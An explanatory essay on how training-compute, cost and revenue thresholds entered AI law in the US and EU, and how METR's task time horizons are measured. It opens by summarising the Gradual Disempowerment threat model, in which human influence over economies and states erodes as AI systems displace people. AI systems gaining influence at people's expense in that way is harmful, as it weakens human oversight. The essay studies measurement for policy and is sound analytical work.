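# What made AI metrics legible to lawmakers, and lessons for indicators of human influence

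## What it means for a measure to be legible to lawmakers

A rule about artificial intelligence has to state which AI systems it covers, and since 2023 lawmakers have mostly done this by the number of calculations used to train a model. A drafter can write "more than 10^26 operations" into a bill, and a company can then check its own figure to know whether the rule applies. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, did much the same. Nobody can yet write an equivalent rule about human control of an economy, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

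Much of the interest in such a sentence comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and because voters and customers can push back. If AI systems come to do the same work more competitively, that dependence weakens. Human influence, the degree to which what people want and do determines how the economy and government behave, could then decline without any AI system seizing power or any sudden leap in capability. Losses in one area would cause losses in another, as when companies that no longer need workers spend their profits on lobbying, and the end state could be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues want metrics because people can't respond to a loss they haven't detected. The usual statistics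 could miss this one because output could grow fast, and people could even get richer, while they lost their say over what the economy produces. They also concede that many of these social systems lack an external reference point to measure against, and they leave open where the critical tipping points lie.

### Inputs, capabilities and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic arithmetic step by a computer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defends the measure as a regulatory tool, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion of these operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, about ten thousand chips would take a year to perform 10^26 operations.

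Compute and money are input metrics, which measure what goes into a system. Capability measures come from testing the finished model. One example is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Social indicators are regularly published statistics, such as unemployment, life expectancy or reported wellbeing. They describe what happens to a society afterwards, which input metrics and capability measures do not. A statistical office with several indicators can weight and combine them into one number, called a composite index, or publish them side by side as a dashboard. An index gives someone drafting a law a single figure to cite, but somebody has to choose the weights. A dashboard needs no weights, but its readers have to decide what to conclude when one indicator rises and another falls.

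A threshold triggers a duty or an action when a measure passes a fixed value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, treats thresholds as an ordinary tool of government. For instance, the Federal Reserve applies extra scrutiny to US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties. Thresholds always misrepresent their subject somewhat, because most risks vary continuously and a threshold divides them at a single point.

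For AI, Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four families:

- **Developer-level:** a property of the company, such as its number of employees.
- **Cost-level:** what went into the model, such as training compute.
- **Model-level:** what the model can do, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.
- **Impact-level:** the model's reach, such as its number of commercial users.

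They advise against the first for AI, because a small firm can build a very influential model, while a headcount rule would catch large old companies that are only trying out the technology. By default, they advise picking the family that matches the rule's purpose. A measure of human influence over an economy is closest to the impact family, though the fit is a little awkward because the measure would describe a whole society rather than one company's product.

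### Where the idea of legibility comes from

Here, a measure is legible if a non-specialist can read it, write it into a rule and apply it without fresh expert judgment in each case. The term adapts an idea that the political scientist James C. Scott applied to whole societies in *Seeing Like a State*. Scott argues that premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects, including who they were, where they lived and what they owned. To tax and conscript them, officials recast local customs that only insiders understood, such as those for naming people or holding land, into a standard form that a distant office could record and monitor. Scott sees permanent surnames, uniform weights and land registers as parts of that effort.

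Scott's model case is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. To exaggerate only slightly, the crown's officials saw a forest as a single number, the revenue its timber could yield in a year. The number left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark they made into medicine, and nearly all the plants and animals. Any analysis has to leave things out, and Scott thinks such simplifications are as vital to welfare and freedom as they are to a despot. But he compares them to abridged maps that, when backed by law, can change what they describe. A state register of taxable landowners, for example, describes a system of land tenure and also creates one by giving its own categories legal effect.

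A compute threshold is a map of this kind. A model has an architecture, training data, users and a way of reaching them, but the rule keeps only one figure, the amount of compute. Leaving out so much information is what lets a lawyer apply the rule.

Scott explains what a state gains from such numbers. The historian Theodore Porter attributes officials' willingness to let numbers limit their own discretion to distrust. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996) restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers* that people insist on impersonal rules where others do not trust their judgment. Close-knit groups can run on tacit knowledge. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts its example of high-energy physicists, who rely heavily on their personal evaluations of one another. Quantification serves people who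 do not know each other, and Porter calls it "a technology of distance". In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's judgment. Regulators feared for investors' confidence and pressed for standard categories, and the accountants largely lost.

Porter's longest example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. The Corps had long worked within a patronage system, under congressmen who were eager to win projects for their districts and did not check its calculations closely. In 1936 Congress required by law that any flood-control project have a ratio of benefits to costs greater than one, a threshold in the modern sense. As spending grew, so did opposition. Electric utilities and railways sent people to the hearings to challenge the Corps's figures. A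 rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, counted benefits differently, and when both agencies wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California, their methods gave contradictory answers. The open political fight lasted more than a decade. Disputes like this one led to uniform methods and the use of academic economists to apply them. *Trust in Numbers*, an essay in which Porter looks back on the book after a quarter of a century, adds that the engineers had taken up the calculation reluctantly. Once they had announced the standard, their opponents could hold them to it in public hearings and legal actions.

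The ratio became law before the agencies had agreed how to calculate it. The same happened with training compute. In 2024, after the US and EU had adopted compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler noted that no standard method for measuring compute existed. They also disagreed with the EU's text over whether to count fine-tuning after the main training run. A measure can therefore enter a rule before anyone has finished standardising it, provided the remaining disputes are about method and not about an official's opinion.

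Porter's account also suggests that compute is appealing partly because an agency that counts operations has much less to defend, which has little to do with how accurate the measure is. If the agency had to declare particular models dangerous instead, it would have to defend each of those judgments against companies that know far more about the models than it does.

### Two lists of desirable features

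Heim and Koessler name six features that make training compute useful to a regulator:

1. It tracks risk. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails.
2. It is easy to measure, from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use.
3. It is hard to circumvent. A company could hold down its score on a benchmark to stay outside a rule and still own a strong model. With a given architecture and training method, it cannot cut compute without getting a weaker one.
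4. Developers know it early, because a run that costs millions of dollars needs a budget beforehand.
5. Outsiders can verify it. The firms that supply computing power can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model or its data.
6. It tracks cost, so a threshold can spare small developers. Heim and Koessler put the computing bill for 10^25 operations at about $7 million, and for 10^26 at about $70 million.

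Bommasani and colleagues highlight three considerations that apply to any threshold, not only compute. Determination time is the earliest moment anyone can know a measure's value. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it gets test results only once the model exists and learns about effects on the public only after release. This limits what a rule can require, because a company that learns only after release that the rule covers it can no longer take special care over its training data. Measurability concerns how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. External verifiability is whether someone other than the measured party can check the value. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope and "null compliance" became widespread.

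Put together, the lists yield four features that might explain why one measure enters law and another does not.

| Feature | Heim and Koessler | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Known before release | Measurable before development and deployment | Determination time |
| One number | Under "easily measurable": compute has a single dimension | Measurability, in part |
| Open to outside checking | Externally verifiable | External verifiability |
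| Hard to game | Difficult to circumvent | Not among the three |

The match is weakest in the second row. Heim and Koessler contrast compute with quantities that have many dimensions, such as data quality, whereas Bommasani and colleagues care more about agreement on method. People can argue for years over the method behind a single number, as the Corps found. The two groups use the same words about outside checking but nearly contradict each other. Heim and Koessler think compute is easier to verify than capabilities, because testing capabilities may require access to sensitive details of the model. Bommasani and colleagues argue that an outsider can rerun a risk evaluation, while verifying compute may require being able to monitor the developer's machines.

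Two of the six features are omitted here. Cost-tracking matters mainly to a lawmaker who wants to spare small firms. Omitting risk-tracking is more serious, since Heim and Koessler call it the most important feature, and perhaps the most controversial. It is whether the measure follows the thing people care about. They describe a chain of imperfect correlations from compute to loss (the model's error in prediction), from loss to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8 and compute and risk were related only through this chain, the two would correlate at only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

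Lawmakers adopted it anyway, so accuracy cannot be the reason they chose it. A measure of human influence could also be legible but wrong, and an accurate one could be useless to someone drafting a law.

Both groups would limit the damage by using compute as a first filter. Heim and Koessler state the general principle that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the duties based on it should be. Passing a compute threshold can justify making a company notify the government and test its model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards to require. By the same reasoning, a rough indicator of human influence could justify an inquiry well before anyone trusted it enough to base a tax on it.

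### Instrumental, conceptual and political use

Researchers who study how governments use evidence distinguish between instrumental, conceptual and political uses of an indicator. Instrumental use changes a decision, as when a law sets a reporting duty that begins at 10^26 operations of training compute. Conceptual use changes how people see a problem. For example, an official might see a chart of compute growing fourfold a year and conclude that AI law will need frequent revision. Political use supports an argument that somebody is already making, as when a senator cites the same chart to support a bill she drafted last year.

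Policymakers rarely use indicators instrumentally, as direct input to decisions. POINT, an EU-funded project on the role of indicators in policymaking, found that such use seemed to be the exception (project report, CORDIS). Research and expert knowledge more often worked by gradually shaping frameworks of thought, or by giving people "ammunition" for their daily political battles. Sebastien, Bauler and Lehtonen (2014) examined two very different cases from the project, composite indicators of sustainable development at EU level and energy indicators in the United Kingdom. Both failed as direct input to policy but had conceptual and political influence. On this evidence, it is normal for a social indicator never to trigger a decision, and training compute is the unusual case that needs explaining.

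The same research casts some doubt on explanations that rest on a measure's features. Sebastien and colleagues found that the quality of the indicators mattered relatively little to the role they played. *The use, non-use and misuse of indicators in sustainability assessment and communication* (2013) says that meeting the criteria for a good indicator does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Bauler (2012) uses a different list of features, which includes legitimacy, credibility and salience. These depend on whether potential users accept where an indicator came from, believe it and find it relevant to a choice they face, whereas a count of FLOP has one dimension whoever reads it. Compute may therefore have succeeded partly because it was available when governments went looking for a number. Separating the effect of timing from that of the four features requires comparing compute with measures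 that have some of those features but lack others, such as training cost, time horizons and social indicators.

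## How training compute and cost entered law

A count of training operations first gained legal force in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or planning to, had to tell the federal government about the training run, the security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the results of its safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of any single-site computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second also had to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would need less than twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry, so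 he needed no vote in Congress. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which also required no vote.

The European Union's negotiators agreed on a compute threshold in December 2023, and it became part of Article 51 of the AI Act the following year. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other grounds listed in an annex to the Act. The EU threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case, whereas the threshold in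 Biden's order triggered only a duty to report.

Four state bills followed in the United States, all of them with the American figure.

| Text | Compute line | Money test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, rescinded January 2025) | 10^26 | None | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 | None | Presumption of systemic risk, with testing and risk reduction |
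| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, liability |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Company revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Public reports and incident reports; above the revenue line, a published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | 10^26 | Company revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Much as in California, with faster incident reports |
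| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | 10^26 | Company revenue, for the heavier duties | Much as in New York, plus outside audits |

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

In a question-and-answer page on the political agreement, the Commission explained that the European threshold of 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the day, which it named as OpenAI's GPT-4 and, probably, Google DeepMind's Gemini. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs from public clues, put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded it. It seems most likely that the negotiators started from those two models and then chose a convenient power of ten, but this is conjecture.

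There may have been a second motive. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for such models and proposing codes of conduct instead, while the European Parliament wanted legislation. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two prominent European developers, were lobbying against the rules. A threshold that applied to two American companies but not to the European ones would have made a compromise easier. This motive is an inference from the timing.

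The White House published no derivation of the 10^26 threshold. Its most likely source is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off above which a regulator might assume that a model could have dangerous capabilities. The executive order used the same number three months later, but the link between the two is conjecture.

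The American threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and no publicly known model exceeded it when Biden signed the order. It is less clear whether the drafters meant to exclude existing models. Doing so may have helped the order, because companies with nothing to report yet had little reason to object.

After that, drafters copied existing thresholds. Biden's order covers a model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The same words appear in SB 1047 and define a frontier model in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that came almost three years after the order. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put 10^26 into an export control on model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. Drafters copy other kinds of thresholds too. When Anthony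 Cimino, who leads federal affairs at the AI developer Anthropic, defended the level of harm at which the company's draft bill would let the government act, he explained that the figure came straight from California law. thezvi reproduces his October 2026 statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

None of these later drafters had to justify 10^26 from scratch, because a government had already used it. The four features that are supposed to explain why compute succeeded don't include precedent, an advantage that a measure of human influence would start without.

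### Adding a price

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well. Critics objected that the second clause would reach ever smaller projects as training methods improved. Wiener removed that clause and added a cost threshold, so that a model's training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill also applied to developers who fine-tuned someone else's covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

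To calculate "cost", the developer had to value the computing at the average market price of cloud services when training started, using its own reasonable assessment. A company with its own chips or a discount from a cloud provider therefore arrived at the same figure as one that paid the full rate. Salaries, data and failed experiments did not count. Because cost was just compute converted into dollars, a developer could work it out before the run began.

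As computing gets cheaper, a run must use more of it to reach a fixed dollar threshold. Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations implies that a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. If the price of computing had then halved, it would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26. The bill adjusted the dollar figure only for inflation, so cheaper chips would have removed models from the law's coverage without a vote. A startup could find this reassuring, but for anyone worried about what a 10^26 model can do, it was a gap in the law, because lower training costs don't make a model less capable.

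The $100 million figure also had no published derivation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in April 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than that to train, which made the figure a familiar shorthand for a frontier model. This may have guided Wiener, but this is a guess.

Developers of models that crossed both lines would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down completely and undergo a yearly outside audit. The state's attorney general could have sued them if their models did serious harm. Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic won some amendments, then judged that the bill's benefits probably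 outweighed its costs. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that Silicon Valley waged a "fierce campaign" against the bill and that a house of AI programmers threw a party when it failed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and criticised its threshold in his veto message. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

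Newsom thus rejected and later accepted the same number. By the time he accepted it, the duties attached to it were much lighter, mostly disclosure, as Heim and Koessler's principle recommends for a crude proxy. The politics had also become easier, since Newsom now had the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and TechCrunch found that Silicon Valley no longer seemed to be "at war" with Wiener's bill. We can't separate the effects of these two changes, but the episode suggests that a lawmaker's objection to a crude measure depends heavily on what the measure triggers.

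### From the price of a model to the revenue of a company

Under SB 53, every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Amendments had cut it from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

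Lawmakers' reasons for replacing training cost with revenue must mostly be inferred. Companies already calculate revenue for tax authorities and investors, while the SB 1047 price was an estimate that no invoice recorded. Events between the two bills had also shown that training cost depends on what is counted. The Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with strong models, and it had priced the final training run of one of them at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Lawmakers also had an existing proposal to draw on, as Anthropic had suggested in July 2025 that transparency rules be limited to companies with roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending.

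The switch partly conflicts with the advice of Bommasani and colleagues against judging AI developers by company size. SB 53 addresses part of their objection by applying a compute threshold first, but a small firm that builds a very powerful model still has lighter duties than a large one.

New York is the clearest case of a revenue test replacing a cost test. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test close to that of SB 1047, based on 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments replaced the cost test with California's definitions. Hochul said she wanted to align the two states. New York seems to have dropped the cost test for uniformity, without finding that cost had failed as a measure.

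The three states' requirements still differ. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and make large developers file ownership details with a state agency. Illinois also requires outside audits.

SB 53 split the technology industry less evenly than SB 1047 had. The Assembly committee lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors, with support from Anthropic and from labour and civil society groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*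 quotes an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, who complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could live with it.

When Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, ran for Congress, Leading the Future picked him as its first target. The political fund has money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Some support for regulation has since come from the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

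Based on public estimates of compute and revenue, the full state duties apply to perhaps half a dozen companies, most likely including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations covered two developers when negotiators agreed on it, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

### The federal contest of 2026

On 4 June 2026, after states had passed their own laws, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It used a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue condition that no state had imposed. Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's frontier rules would cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers.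 The draft would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that a single bill on so many subjects would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its authors broke it up. The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the framework "risk-based" and then describes tiers that depend on the size of the developer. There are three of them:

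- **Frontier developer:** anyone who has trained a model above 10^26, or started to. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developer:** one that over the previous 36 months also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly compliance audit.
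- **Very large frontier developer:** one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also hire a licensed outside organisation to judge continuously whether its precautions are adequate.

Wiener's bill counted the cost of one training run, while the FRONTIER Act counts everything a company and its affiliates spend on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, whether they book it as an expense or an asset. Spending mostly determines which developers qualify, because a developer able to spend $1 billion will usually meet the revenue threshold of $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) likewise describes the upper tiers as based on development spending. The summary also lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and a power for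 the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill focused on only a "handful of companies". His description fits the upper tiers better than the lowest, which has no monetary threshold and will cover more developers as training gets cheaper.

Anthropic wanted a lower compute threshold and a higher financial one. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes rules for models above 10^25 whose developers either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic probably chose the lower figure because of its earlier concern about missed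 models, though it gives no reason in its summary.

A laboratory that spends billions on research and sells nothing would fall under Anthropic's rules, which require revenue or spending, but it would stay in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, whose upper tiers require both.

In October the company turned the framework into a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a report of 16 October that Anthropic's representatives had been showing it to members of Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former adviser on AI, attacked the bill within a day. In a post on X, quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that the bill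 as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

David Sacks returned to the point on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, about 100 times the proposed threshold. He argued that developers of much weaker systems would therefore face compliance costs that rich laboratories can easily absorb, and that the rules would protect the companies they were meant to restrain.

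Anthropic seems never to have directly answered the point about the level of the compute threshold. Cimino's statement in October responded to four other criticisms of the draft bill. The company had replied earlier to the broader charge. In October 2025, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, one of its founders, had argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". In August 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

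The framework's own wording offers a better answer to Sacks, because it covers only developers that also pass a financial test of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. If his figure for the frontier is right, he is right about how far 10^25 is from it. He is also right that a training run of that size has become cheap, since a well-funded startup can afford Heim and Koessler's $7 million. But a startup with one such run falls far short of either sum, and moving the compute threshold would not change the duties of any company below them.

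The level of the financial test matters for mid-sized companies. Anthropic's framework would cover a software company that earns $600 million a year from AI products and trains its own model with 2 × 10^25 operations, while the FRONTIER Act and all three state laws would not. There could be many such companies in a few years if AI revenues keep growing, which lends some support to Sacks's "eventually". This assumes that the draft bill kept the financial test. If it did not, Sacks's objection would be strong. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, attributes the test to the June framework and does not list it among the bill's own terms.

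People who wanted stricter rules criticized the same draft for other reasons. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought it pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Cimino answered four criticisms, which concerned the override of state laws, the court procedure for blocking a model, the amount of harm needed to trigger that procedure, and whether the text accounted for that summer's security incidents.

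Later developments have made both bills out of date. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would not override stricter state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that it adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that improve themselves. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, which wants one national standard in place of state laws, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office had quoted praising the original bill.

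Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) record in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, along with any thresholds it contains.

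## How task time horizons are measured and where governments use them

None of these laws and bills sets a threshold by what a finished model can do. The best-known measure of that kind is the time horizon, proposed in March 2025 by METR, a California research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure both GPT-2, released in 2019, and the far stronger models of 2025 on one scale. A single benchmark can rarely do this, because older models score near zero on a test hard enough for the newest one.

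### From tasks to a number of hours

The procedure has five steps:

1. Assemble tasks. The first version had 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.
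2. Time skilled people on them. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 timed attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person can't drag far upwards. For 21 tasks METR had no human times, so researchers estimated the length.
3. Run the AI model on every task several times, and count each run as a pass or a fail. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task.
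4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results, with the logarithm of human time along the horizontal axis.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve in the fourth step has the formula

success probability = logistic(b × (log2 h − log2 t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A computer searches for the values of h and b that best fit the model's passes and failures. The difference between the logarithms is the number of doublings between the two lengths. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, that difference is zero and the probability of success is one half.

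Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and b is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is logistic(1.2), or about 77%. A two-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the chance drops to about 35%.

Nothing in the method requires 50%. The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate:

| Required success rate | Horizon of the illustrative model |
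|---|---|
| 20% | about 5 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | about 12 minutes |
| 99% | about 18 seconds |

This model's developer could advertise a horizon of five hours and a critic could cite one of 18 seconds, and both would be accurate. The gap is also large for real models. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR (2026), in a March post on how much the results depend on statistical choices, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Figures in the same post imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

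A safety regulator would presumably prefer a 99% horizon to either, but METR can't supply one. According to an estimate in a January note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

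Even the 80% figures are in dispute. METR's March post concluded that errors in the task lengths probably make them too low, and that the true values might be about a fifth higher, though this is very uncertain. A statistical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concluded instead that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. It argues that METR's curve ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and so describes a task of typical difficulty. A model could pass 80% of a mix of easier and harder tasks only if the tasks were much shorter. The two results partly answer different questions, so a legislator who wrote "80%" into a bill would have to know whether it meant 80% success on tasks of typical difficulty or across tasks of varying difficulty.

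### What an hour stands for

A two-hour horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long a model can work without supervision. Models usually finish much faster than people do. "Half the time" describes a model's success across tasks, rather than an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the series, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

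The hours-long horizons also apply only to software tasks. METR reported in its January note that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

A time horizon also depends on whose hours are counted, which isn't clear from the phrase "eight-hour task." METR's contractors start each task with little background, as a new hire would. On some repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, eight hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half. The horizon is therefore a better guide to replacing a freelancer than to replacing an experienced employee.

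### The series and its ceiling

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, or roughly every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. These are five of them:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
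| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

METR's new estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer than its previous one, while its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter. The estimates for these unchanged models differed mainly because METR had added, dropped and rewritten tasks, and to a lesser extent because it had switched testing software. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

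On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. An extra term had made every curve a little too shallow, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January values for the strongest models are therefore somewhat too high.

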